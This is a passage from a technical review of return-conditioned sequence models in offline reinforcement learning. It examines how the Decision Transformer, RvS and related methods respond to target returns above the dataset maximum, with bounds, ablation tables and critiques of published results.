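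On the AntMaze medium-diverse data, the method scored 60, compared with 30 for the best earlier sequence model and 70 for implicit Q-learning. In locomotion it averaged 86.3, 2.2 points above the best earlier sequence model. Gautam and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the dense rewards, which make a failure late in the episode matter less. High prediction error doesn't always mean poor play, since models trained with the value function still had long stretches above the threshold even when their scores had caught up.

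### Coverage of the returns met on the way

A pair may also be possible but so rare that the network learns little about it. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, relate the policy's shortfall to how often the data contains two returns. From the starting state, the behaviour policy obtains the optimal policy's return with probability at least $\alpha^\star$, and the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$. Their theorem bounds the gap to the optimal policy:

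$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_f) \le \left(\frac{1}{\alpha^\star} + 3\right) H^2 \varepsilon + \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + \frac{1}{\alpha^\star}\right) H^2 C.$$

$J$ is the expected return, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the probability that a reward or next state differs from the one given by a deterministic rule. $C$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes the subtraction rule, $f(s) = f(s') + r$, whenever the policy moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and receives $r$. The first target and the rewards therefore determine every later target, which is why the coverage conditions only mention the starting state. A method that predicts a new target at each step generally breaks this assumption.

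The bound is loose. With ten steps, no randomness and both probabilities at 0.1, it comes to $2{,}000\,C$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 10, so the bound is informative only for $C$ below 0.005. A request of 120 in the ten-step game has $\alpha_f = 0$, so the theorem gives no bound. The theorem is more useful as a qualitative argument for giving rare, high-return trajectories more weight in training.

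Bai and colleagues do this in their Return-rebalanced Value-regularized Decision Transformer (RVDT). They add a term to the loss that pulls the policy towards an expert policy $\pi_e$ on a subset $D_e$ of expert trajectories:

$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D_e} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \hat R_t, \text{history}) \,\|\, \pi_e(\cdot \mid s_t)\right).$$

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this is provably equivalent to multiplying the weight of every expert trajectory by $1 + \lambda$. If 5% of the trajectories are expert and $\lambda = 1$, their share of the training weight rises to 9.5%. Reweighting can't help with a pair that no trajectory contains, because its weight stays zero. Another term rewards actions that have high values under a learned value function.

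RVDT averages 91.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 89.4 for the Q-value regularized Transformer and 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. Tests of its components on the three bodies show where the gains come from. In the table, a deterministic policy outputs one action and a stochastic policy outputs a distribution.

| Added to the Decision Transformer | Deterministic policy | Stochastic policy |
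|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.6 | – |
| Duplicated expert trajectories | – | 103.7 |
| Expert term | – | 104.0 |
| Value term | 105.6 | 104.1 |
| Value term and duplicates | – | 105.5 |
| Value term and expert term | 106.1 | 109.1 |

The gain from 100.6 to 103.7 can't be attributed to duplication alone, because the policy type also changed. Adding the expert term to the value term raises the score by 0.5 points for a deterministic policy and 5.0 for a stochastic one. Duplicating trajectories raises it by only 1.4. The 109.1 average includes a Walker2d score of 118.7, but the score in the main results is 112.7 for what appears to be the same dataset. Using the lower score would reduce the average to 107.1.

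Rebalancing seems to help more when data is scarce. On reduced datasets for three mazes with sparse rewards, RVDT beat the Q-value regularized Transformer in 11 of 12 comparisons, with average leads of about 14 to 51 points. On AntMaze, however, it scored 59.0, below implicit Q-learning's 66.8. None of these comparisons varies the requested return, so they are stronger evidence for the training method than for the theorem.

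### How much of the return sequence the model needs

The Decision Transformer's input includes every earlier target in its window, and Wang and colleagues argue that these are redundant. Each return-to-go differs from the next by exactly one reward, so the sequence

$$\hat R_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat R_t$$

contains the same information as the latest return-to-go $\hat R_t$ and the rewards received since the window began. In the standard model of partly observed environments, past observations and actions are enough to work out what state the environment is probably in. The past rewards then add nothing to the decision.

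Their Decoupled Decision Transformer therefore processes only observations and actions, which reduces the input from $3K$ tokens to $2K$. The target enters after the transformer, through adaptive layer normalisation. This module first standardises the transformer's output vector $x$ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving $\bar x$, and then rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the target:

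$$x' = \left(1 + \gamma(\hat R_t)\right) \odot \bar x + \beta(\hat R_t).$$

A single linear layer computes the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the target, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Another layer turns $x'$ into an action.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler change, which keeps the original architecture but masks every target except the latest.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Earlier targets masked | Decoupled |
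|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking the earlier targets changed no score by more than 1.5 points, which is good evidence that they are redundant in locomotion. But it raised the average score by only 0.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the full redesign, which undermines the claim that this redundancy was limiting the Decision Transformer's performance. Most of the redesign's improvement must come from how the latest target enters the network, or from the shorter sequence. Nearly half of the improvement comes from Hopper medium alone.

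All three versions scored 0.93 on the tile-sliding game 2048, in which the agent received a reward of 1 for creating a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The target never changes before the agent succeeds, so the earlier copies can't contain any extra information.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, a later paper by the same group, generalises the design as SlimDT, which merges the returns either with the states before they enter the transformer or with the transformer's output. If the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, using two thirds of the tokens takes 4/9 of the computation, or 5/9 if a cross-attention layer merges the returns. SlimDT's nine locomotion scores are identical to those of the Decoupled Decision Transformer, so they don't add an independent test.

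The new evidence comes from Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand spins a pen, hammers a nail or opens a door. Adaptive layer normalisation failed there, but cross-attention, which lets the model relate each state to returns at other steps, worked much better. The paper's explanation is that Adroit rewards jump after tiny changes in the state, so the past rewards in the return sequence reveal events that are hard to detect from the states. That would limit the redundancy argument to tasks where states and actions contain everything relevant.

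The experiments don't fully establish this explanation. Appending an expanded version of each step's return to its state also injects only one return at a time, yet it averaged 45.6 on Adroit. The normalisation module itself may therefore have caused part of the failure. SlimDT's headline average of 53.1, against 32.2 for the Decision Transformer, uses the best of eight cross-attention variants on each dataset. The best single variant averaged 48.3.

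Neither design removes the mismatch between the state and the remaining target, because both still start from a preset return and subtract rewards. Discarding the earlier targets only rules out an unfamiliar sequence of targets.

### Subtracting or predicting again

A target predicted from the current situation can correct for earlier events whose effects persist in a running balance. Suppose the ten-step game's data includes perfect play from the halfway point. An accurate predictor of the highest return the data supports would set the target to 50 there, whatever happened earlier. Subtracting the rewards earned so far from an initial target of 80 would leave 80 after a failed start and 30 after a perfect one. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) calls prediction the more practical approach, citing Reinformer and the Autotuned Decision Transformer, which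 derives its targets from learned value functions.

In the most direct comparison, Zhuang and colleagues found that Reinformer performed clearly better in AntMaze with predicted targets than with the dataset maximum. AntMaze gives no reward before the goal, so subtracting rewards leaves the target unchanged until then, and the experiment compares a changing target with a constant one. The result therefore provides little evidence about locomotion, where subtraction changes the target at every step.

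With prediction, the user also loses control over the total return. Reaching exactly 60 points, perhaps to produce an opponent of moderate skill, requires a record of what the policy has already earned, and a predictor that always outputs the highest supported return does not keep one. This hardly matters to a user who only wants the highest score, for whom prediction is probably the safer choice if the predictor is accurate.

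Changing how targets are produced can also create a mismatch. An earlier method, the Q-learning Decision Transformer, replaces the training labels with learned values, but Hu and colleagues report that it still has trouble with "unmatched RTG [return-to-go] values during inference".

Predicted targets may also cause problems for a model that takes its earlier targets as input, because in training the difference between two consecutive targets was always the reward. In the three-action example for R2CSL, the program requests 81 and then 35, which implies a reward of 46, but the policy earned 65. This conflict doesn't arise if the model uses only the latest target, or if the program replaces the earlier predictions in the history with values consistent with the rewards, for example by adding the rewards since each step to the current target.

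## Requests above the best return in the data: what policies do

Suppose the best trajectory in a dataset has a return of 60, and a user raises the target from 60 to 80 and then to 100. The policy's average return can follow one of three patterns, shown here with invented scores.

| Response | Target 60 | Target 80 | Target 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 58 | 71 | 83 |
| Levels off | 58 | 59 | 58 |
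| Collapses | 58 | 30 | 5 |

If the achieved return keeps rising as the request goes above the best return in the data, the policy does better than its data and a high request helps. If the achieved return levels off, any high request works. If it collapses, the same request can make a decent policy perform no better than chance. The training loss doesn't show which of these will happen, because it only covers returns that occur in the data.

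### Requested and achieved returns for the Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues ran the Decision Transformer over a wide range of target returns on eight tasks: four Atari games, three locomotion bodies with medium-replay data, and Reacher. The achieved return was highly correlated with the requested one on every task, and on Seaquest the policy still benefited from targets above the best return in the dataset. They conclude that the Decision Transformer is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

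The Seaquest result is modest, because the plot covers scores from 0 to about 3 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. The published targets suggest that the training labels count clipped rewards. If they do, the policy may have exceeded the marked maximum without beating the best recorded game, though the plot would still show that requests above every training label helped.

### RvS and the Decision Transformer on Walker2d

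Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied requests above the best return in the dataset. They would ideally like the achieved return to keep rising as the request increases, but consider this hard or even impossible with poor data. Their practical goal is a policy whose return levels off.

Nguyen and colleagues trained RvS and the Decision Transformer on three Walker2d datasets and raised the target return well past the dataset maximum. On the medium-replay data, where most trajectories have low returns, RvS's return rose with the target up to a point and then dropped quickly. RvS did not show this drop on the medium and medium-expert data. The Decision Transformer's return levelled off on all three datasets. They conclude that both data quality and architecture matter.

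Their scores for a single high target, the expert return, are less consistent. On Walker2d medium-replay, RvS averaged 54.0 over ten seeds and the Decision Transformer 53.4, so the two did about equally well. On Hopper medium-replay, RvS did far better, with 87.7 against 56.4. RvS failed severely on HalfCheetah, where it scored 16.2 on the medium data and −0.4 on the medium-replay data, compared with 42.5 and 34.5 for the Decision Transformer.

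Low average returns in the data therefore don't guarantee a collapse. How far the request exceeds the best return in the data probably matters too. For HalfCheetah, an expert's return is especially far above the returns in the data.

RvS and the Decision Transformer have similar D4RL scores, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) infers from this that return conditioning matters more than the transformer. But the published RvS scores come from targets tuned for each dataset, so they don't show what either architecture does when the requested return is far too high.

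### Whether attention can ignore the return

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the Decision Transformer's stability to its attention layers, which compute how much each token contributes to the output. The return is a separate token, so the model can give it little weight and still predict the action well from the states. RvS takes the state and return as a single input and has no such mechanism.

To test this, they built DT-Concat, a variant that joins the state and the return at each step into a single token. Its achieved return depended strongly on the requested return and fell quickly once the request exceeded the returns in the data. This is good evidence because DT-Concat keeps the history and the undivided return that RvS lacks, so neither of those differences can explain the drop.

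However, the experiment doesn't establish the mechanism. A network with a joined input could also learn to give the return a weight near zero, so joining only makes the return harder to ignore.

Layer normalisation may contribute too. The Decision Transformer rescales each embedded token to a standard size, so doubling an already extreme return changes its token very little and leaves the state's token unaffected. If the return and state were combined in one token, an extreme return could leave the state with little influence on it. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the attention weights as the target rises.

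Merging the target return with other inputs doesn't always cause performance to collapse. SlimDT merges them, yet its performance on Hopper medium-expert didn't drop when the target was twice the expert return, perhaps because half of that dataset comes from an expert policy.

If attention can place almost no weight on an extreme target return, it can do the same with an ordinary one. A policy whose behavior stays flat as the target rises above the dataset maximum may therefore hardly respond to its target at any level.

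### ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), weights trajectories so the network trains more on high-return data, and adds a conservative penalty that specifies what the network should do when the target is too high.

The weighting sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return. To draw a training trajectory, the program picks a bin $b$ with probability

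$$P(b) \propto \frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\, \exp\left(-\frac{G_{\max} - \bar G_b}{\kappa}\right)$$

and then picks a trajectory at random from that bin. Here $f_b$ is the share of trajectories in the bin, $\bar G_b$ is their average return and $G_{\max}$ is the dataset maximum. The exponential favours bins near the top, and a smaller $\kappa$ favours them more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the gap between the maximum and the 90th percentile of the returns, so it adapts to each dataset.

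The fraction, with $\lambda = 0.01$, limits the influence of nearly empty bins. It is 0.97 for a bin with 30% of the trajectories, 0.5 for one with 1%, and 0.09 for one with 0.1%. Without it, the network might train repeatedly on the same one or two lucky trajectories.

For example, suppose the dataset maximum is 100 and the 90th percentile is 60, so $\kappa = 40$. A bin with 60% of the trajectories and an average return of 10 gets a weight of $0.98 \times e^{-90/40} = 0.10$. A bin with 0.5% of the trajectories and an average return of 98 gets a weight of $0.33 \times e^{-2/40} = 0.32$. The program picks the small bin about three times as often as the large one, and each trajectory in it appears about 370 times as often as one from the large bin. The low-return trajectories still appear, so the network can learn from them.

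Weighting can't provide examples above the dataset maximum, because there are none. The conservative penalty creates them artificially. For each trajectory $\tau$ above the 95th percentile, the program adds a random amount $\varepsilon$ to all of its returns-to-go and penalises the network if its action then differs from the recorded one:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|\tau|} \sum_{t} \left\| a_t - \pi_\theta\left(s_t, \omega_t^{\varepsilon}\right) \right\|^2, \qquad \omega_t^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\hat R_t + \varepsilon}{H - t + 1}.$$

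The length of the trajectory is $|\tau|$, and $\alpha = 1$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $G_\tau$ for the trajectory's own return, the program draws

$$\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{U}\left[G_{\max} - G_\tau,\; G_{\max} - G_\tau + \sqrt{12}\,\sigma\right], \qquad \sigma = 1{,}000.$$

The lower limit keeps the inflated target at or above the dataset maximum. The factor $\sqrt{12}$ gives the noise a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so its range is about 3,464 points wide. If the best trajectory returned 5,000 and this one returned 4,800, the inflated target at the first step lies between 5,000 and 8,464.

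In effect, the penalty trains the network to respond to any requested return above the maximum in the data by cloning the behaviour of the best 5% of trajectories. Without the penalty, its response would be arbitrary.

The choice of percentile matters. On Walker2d medium-replay, applying the penalty to all trajectories, or to the better half, gave poor results because it tied high requests to the actions in mediocre trajectories. Setting the penalty strength to $\alpha = 0$ did not prevent the collapse, and $\alpha = 10$ hurt performance, while values in between gave similar scores.

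### Results when requesting the expert return

Nguyen and colleagues used the same settings on all nine locomotion datasets and always requested the expert return. The first four score columns are for RvS, and the last two are for the Decision Transformer (DT).

| Dataset | RvS | Weighting only | Penalty only | RvS with CWBC | DT | DT with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium | 73.3 | 54.5 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
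| Walker2d medium-replay | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 102.2 | 104.1 | 102.1 | 107.6 | 99.8 | 108.2 |
| Hopper medium | 56.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 87.7 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 108.8 | 108.4 | 101.0 | 110.0 | 95.4 | 103.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 16.2 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
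| HalfCheetah medium-replay | −0.4 | −0.8 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 83.4 | 69.1 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 61.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

CWBC raised the RvS average from 64.6 to 76.5, and most of the gain came from the penalty. Weighting alone lowered the average because it didn't prevent the collapse on HalfCheetah, but adding it to the penalty raised the average by 3.4 points.

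About 70% of CWBC's total gain for RvS comes from the three HalfCheetah datasets, and much of that gain could be had by lowering the target return. Emmons and colleagues came within 2.4 points of CWBC on each of the three with tuned targets, so CWBC mainly spares the user the search for a lower target there. Walker2d medium-replay is stronger evidence for CWBC. RvS scores 72.8 there with CWBC, well above both the 54.0 it scores with an untuned target and the 60.6 that Emmons and colleagues reached by tuning.

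Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between their plain RvS scores and the original scores to not tuning the target return. That can't be the whole explanation, because their untuned policy scored higher on Hopper medium-replay (87.7) than the tuned original (73.5). Comparisons between the two papers are therefore approximate.

The Decision Transformer's average score rose from 66.7 to 71.9. The paper develops the penalty for RvS and describes the Decision Transformer as already conservative, so the improvement presumably comes from the weighting. Nearly half of the improvement comes from Hopper medium-replay, where the original Decision Transformer's scores had a spread of 20 points across seeds.

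A simple alternative is to keep only the tenth of the trajectories with the highest returns. Training RvS on this subset reduced its average to 56.5 without the penalty and 71.8 with it. Behaviour cloning, which needs no target return, averaged 74.0 when trained on the same subset. CWBC averaged only 2.5 points more than behaviour cloning overall, and its advantage was on the replay data, where it averaged 67.0 against behaviour cloning's 59.7.

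#### Atari and AntMaze

For Atari, Nguyen and colleagues used the same four games and the same targets as Chen and colleagues.

| Game | Target relative to dataset maximum | RvS | RvS with penalty | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 × | 126.9 | 163.0 | 237.3 | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 1 × | 75.7 | 84.1 | 90.4 | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 5 × | −0.4 | 12.4 | 19.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
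| Seaquest | 5 × | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

When the target return was five times the maximum, RvS without the penalty scored about the same as random play. Adding the penalty brought its score back close to that of behaviour cloning. The Decision Transformer's performance did not collapse in either game.

Nguyen and colleagues also say that CWBC far exceeded the best return in the data on Qbert and Seaquest, and they take this as evidence that the penalty still allows extrapolation. But behaviour cloning, which uses no target return, scored nearly as well on Qbert and better on Seaquest, so this comparison probably also mixes clipped rewards with game points.

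The AntMaze tasks are a useful control because their return is either 0 or 1, so a request for success is never above the dataset maximum. As expected, the penalty barely changed the average success rate, which was 18.3% without it and 18.2% with it. Weighting alone raised the rate to 29.2%.

### Clipping the target to the dataset maximum

A user can also avoid the problem without retraining anything, by never requesting more than the data contains:

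$$g_1 = \min(g_{\text{requested}},\, G_{\max}).$$

Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea by running RvS on the three Walker2d datasets with targets of 0.8 and 1 times the dataset's maximum return and 1 and 2 times the expert return. The best target was 0.8 times the maximum on the medium data and the maximum itself on the other two datasets. When RvS was trained with CWBC and given the expert return as its target, it matched or exceeded the best score it had reached without CWBC at any of these targets.

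They object to clipping because the best fixed value depends on the dataset, so the user still has to tune it, and because clipping rules out any extrapolation beyond the data.

The objection about tuning has some merit, but clipping at the maximum takes one line of code and was the best of the four options on two of three datasets. The objection about extrapolation is weaker. The penalty also trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions when the request is too high, and the Atari results don't clearly show that the policy played better than its data. Clipping loses little return unless the achieved return would have kept rising with the request, and clear cases of that are rare.

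For an already trained policy, clipping is probably the sensible default. CWBC is worth considering if the user is training RvS anyway, particularly on replay data, where it improved scores more than choosing a better target did.

Even if the initial target is clipped, subtracting rewards from it can cause mismatches later in the episode. Reinformer and R2CSL predict the highest supported return at every step, which amounts to clipping the target separately for each state.

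### Requests in a gridworld

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained an unusually small model, which makes it easier to see how the policy responds to its target. The agent must reach a goal square on a grid while obstacles move at random. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. Hitting a wall or an obstacle gives −1 and ends the episode, and running out of time gives 0. The training trajectories came from a PPO agent that was still learning. The best model had a single layer and received only the current state and target.

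The plot of achieved against requested return is S-shaped. The two match at −1, where the agent reliably fails, at 0, where it survives without finishing, and near 1, where it reliably reaches the goal. A return of exactly 1 is impossible because of the time discount, so the top of the requested range lies slightly outside the training data. The agent's success at high targets is consistent with achieved return levelling off above the best return in the data, but it does not show what happens with extreme requests.

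Targets between −1 and 0 are also outside the training data, although they lie between returns that it contains. No single episode can return −0.5, so a policy could match that target only on average, for example by colliding in half of its episodes and surviving in the others. The model was not trained to do this, and Joseph Bloom argues that this part of the curve should not count against it.

Low positive returns are possible but rare in the data. A request for 0.3 produced a return closer to 0.8, which was much more common. To earn 0.3, the agent would have to reach the goal at roughly the right time late in the episode. A commenter on the post objected that random obstacles shouldn't prevent the agent from getting this right on average. Bloom agreed that it might with unlimited data, but suspected that the training set had too few such examples and that the loss penalized finishing at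 the wrong time too lightly. A target well below the dataset maximum can therefore still be unreliable.

The post also shows that a trained model's attention can ignore the requested return, at least in some states. One of the model's two attention heads attended to the state instead of the target whenever something was directly in front of the agent. This helped the agent avoid obstacles, because attending to a positive target increased the model's preference for moving forward. The trigger here was an object in the agent's path, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' explanation requires the trigger to be an unfamiliar return.

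### Target sweeps from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments are broadly consistent with the collapse of RvS. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, raising the normalised target from 70 to 110 cut RvS's score on HalfCheetah medium by about 40%. On Walker2d medium-replay, the score rose at 90 before falling sharply at 110, so a user who tested only 70 and 90 could easily miss the problem.

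In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the highest-return trajectories from the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay data before training. They then requested a range of returns, some above the new maximum. The removed trajectories show that higher returns are achievable, whereas with an ordinary dataset, a policy that levels off may have reached the limit of the task.

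The Decision Transformer often missed the requested return where the remaining data was sparse. Pei and colleagues' method, which checks several candidate actions with a learned value function, achieved returns closer to the request, including near and above the highest return left in the data. If the request exceeds the estimated value of every candidate, the method picks the candidate with the highest estimated value, so its return levels off by design.

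*DecisionLLM* (2026), which uses a large language model as the policy, raised the initial target in steps of 20 on a task with a theoretical maximum of 300.

| Target | Achieved return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 152.0 | 27.9 |
| 200 | 202.3 | 33.5 |
| 280 | 219.1 | 51.4 |
| 300 | 217.1 | 54.6 |

The evidence only supports a levelling off at 300, because a drop of 2 points is negligible with a spread of more than 50. The paper calls the drop a decline and attributes it to the limit of what the model can learn. The flattening also starts much earlier, since raising the target from 100 to 200 added 50 points, while raising it from 200 to 300 added 15. The policy's returns were above the target for low requests and below it for high ones.

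A flat response can also mean that the policy barely uses its target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tested the Decision Transformer and several successors at targets 100 points of return apart, with 30 episodes for each. On HalfCheetah, the target hardly affected the policies. This conflicts with the 2021 plots, in which the Decision Transformer matched its targets almost perfectly on HalfCheetah medium-replay.

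On HalfCheetah medium, the Decision Transformer scores 42.6 when asked for a high return, and the root-mean-square gap between its requested and achieved scores was 29.2. If the targets covered the whole scale from 0 to 100, a policy that scored 42.6 whatever the request would have a gap of 29.8, and one that matched every request up to 42.6 and then levelled off would have a gap of 25.1. The reported gap is closer to that of the policy that ignores its target, but the two policies' gaps differ by less than 5 points because most of the error comes from requests above 42.6, which neither could meet.

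The same paper calls very large targets a standard way to evaluate these models. This works for a policy whose return levels off at high targets, whatever the reason, but the score doesn't show whether the policy would follow a lower target. With RvS, it can produce a score near zero for a network that does well with a smaller target.

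## Why training does not settle the response to an extreme request

A policy that levels off at high targets and one that collapses can have exactly the same training loss. The reason is in the formula for the ideal policy,

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

If no recorded action in state $s$ led to a return of $g$, then $P_\beta(g \mid s,a)$ is zero for all of those actions, and the denominator is also zero. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the policy "undefined" for such a request. A network still outputs an action, as it does for any input.

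The loss has the same gap. With unlimited data it equals, up to a constant,

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{s,g} P_\beta(s,g)\; D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_\beta(\cdot \mid s,g) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s,g)\right),$$

so each pair of state and return counts in proportion to its frequency. A pair that never occurs has weight zero, and the policy can do anything there at no cost.

In the two-step game from the first section, going left returned 2, right then up returned 2, and right then down returned 5. If the user requests 6, the data doesn't determine the first move, because no recorded game returned 6. If the policy goes left, it ends with 2. If it goes right, it earns 1 and the target falls to 5, but the recorded labels in the right-hand room are 1 and 4, so the data doesn't determine the second move either. A policy that goes right with probability $p$ and then down with probability $q$ averages $2 + 3pq$.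 Training doesn't determine $p$ or $q$ for this request, so the average could be anything from 2 to 5.

Read strictly, the formula is undefined for nearly every request in locomotion, where exact returns almost never repeat. This rarely matters for a request between two recorded returns, because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs and the data constrains its output on both sides. Above the highest recorded return, the data constrains the output on one side only.

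### How the input format fills the gap

A network's output far from its training data depends on its design and its random starting weights. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) fitted small networks, none of them a policy, to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, then evaluated them outside the training range. Plain networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, continued the trend at the edge of the data without limit. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the output soon levelled off.

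Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one layer normalisation keeps the output bounded on average over random starting weights. They show that some layer-normalised networks minimise the training loss and still produce arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on how gradient descent reaches the final weights from the starting ones.

In the theory of very wide networks, the trained output at a new input includes the network's output there before training, which depends on the random starting weights. Training cancels this random part at the training points, but generally not far from them. Two runs on the same data from different starting weights can therefore respond differently to the same extreme request.

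#### A number joined to the state

RvS appends the requested average reward $\omega$ to the state and feeds both into ReLU layers. For a large enough $\omega$, the request alone decides which units are active, barring weights of exactly zero. Over any limited range of states, the whole network then reduces to

$$a = u\,\omega + V s + v,$$

with the same $u$, $V$ and $v$ in every state. The action grows with the request, and the network can no longer switch between different responses to the state, such as pushing off and landing.

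Suppose a motor accepts torques from −1 to 1, and in some state the policy's output rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as the requested return goes from 4 to 5, the highest return in the data. If the trend continues, the motor reaches full torque at a request of 8 and stays there for anything higher. The slope at the edge of the data depends on a few of the best trajectories, so a second training run might fit the data about equally well but slope down by 0.2 per unit there. If that trend continues, the motor reaches full torque in the opposite direction at a request of 12.

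This account is inferred from the architecture. The collapses in return that Nguyen and colleagues measured are consistent with it, but confirming it would require examining the actions and hidden units. A moderately high request may also be too low for the formula above to hold.

#### A separate token made from a number

In the Decision Transformer for locomotion, a linear layer maps the return $R$ to a vector $wR + b$, which then passes through layer normalisation. The normalisation removes the vector's mean and fixes its length, so only its direction matters. As $R$ grows, that direction approaches that of $w$, so an extreme request produces a token close to a fixed limit.

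How close that limit is to the tokens seen in training depends on the learned weights. Suppose $w$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long after their means are removed. The token then points 45° away from $b$ at $R = 1$, 63° at 2, 79° at 5 and 90° in the limit. If the training returns go up to 5 on this scale, even an infinite request turns the token by just 11° more, and the policy may well act as it does at the dataset maximum. If the training returns stop at 1, an extreme request can turn the token by another 45°, into directions that never occurred in training.

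For Atari, Chen and colleagues replaced the normalisation with a tanh function, which keeps each entry of the vector between −1 and 1 and so also levels off. They found no significant difference in performance.

Keeping an action within bounds does not ensure that it is a good action. DT-Concat, the joined-token variant that Nguyen and colleagues tested, did badly at high targets even though it presumably kept the transformer's layer normalisation, so normalisation alone is unlikely to explain the Decision Transformer's stability.

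#### A discrete token that only other games used

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer has a separate learned vector for each of its 121 return tokens. This format does not encode that 90 is larger than 80, so the network has no trend to continue unless it learns one. Users also cannot request a return above 100.

A request for 90 in Gravitar is extreme because clipped returns there reach only about 6. The vector for 90 has been trained, but on other games, such as Breakout and Krull. If the network learned from those games that high tokens go with skilled play, the request might work in Gravitar too. The network might instead associate the token with situations specific to those games, or the token might have no effect on a Gravitar screen. A token that no game used would keep roughly its random starting vector, so its effect would be arbitrary.

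This reasoning is untested. The closest evidence is that Tatematsu and Wachi got better results by excluding returns that no expert episode achieved, but their method also changes the odds among achievable returns, so the exclusion may not explain all of the improvement. A clean test would use one trained model on one game and compare the results of requesting the highest return token recorded in that game with the results of requesting tokens recorded only in other games.

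### Returns that are present but rare

A return that occurs in the data, however rarely, has a defined ideal response. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how close this response comes to the request under three conditions:

1. Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy obtains the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f > 0$.
2. Near-determinism: at every step, the reward or the next state departs from a fixed rule with probability at most $\epsilon$.
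3. Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$.

With $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $f(s_1)$ is the initial target and $J$ the expected return. In a fully deterministic environment the right-hand side is zero for any positive coverage. Otherwise, when coverage falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the bracket grows from 12 to 1,002. Rare returns are more exposed to randomness because accidents can account for a larger share of them.

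This theorem assumes unlimited data. For a policy $\hat\pi$ trained on a finite dataset, a further result bounds the additional loss:

$$J(\hat\pi_f) \ge J(\pi_f) - H^2\sqrt{2L(\hat\pi)}\;\cdot\; C_f/\alpha_f.$$

$L$ is the loss defined at the start of this section, and $C_f$ has the same meaning as $C$ in the R2CSL bound. Coverage must now be at least $\alpha_f$ in every state for that state's target. As with R2CSL, the square root shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ if the model can represent the ideal policy, so if coverage falls by a factor of 100, keeping the same bound requires $100^4$, or a hundred million, times as much data.

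The table combines these results. Its second column assumes ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, so no policy can miss a supported request by more than 10 points.

| Coverage | Bound on the ideal policy's shortfall | Expected examples in 1,000 trajectories | Chance of no example | Data needed to keep the finite-data bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 100 | practically 0 | 1 × |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 10 | 0.004% | 10,000 × |
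| 0.001 | 10.02 | 1 | 37% | 100,000,000 × |

At a coverage of 0.001, the first bound no longer guarantees anything. The last column is probably far too pessimistic for an actual network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is the best possible rate, and they point out that a suitably structured model can use low-return trajectories to learn about high returns. Just collecting 100 examples of the rare return takes 100 times as much data, which may be closer to the amount needed in practice.

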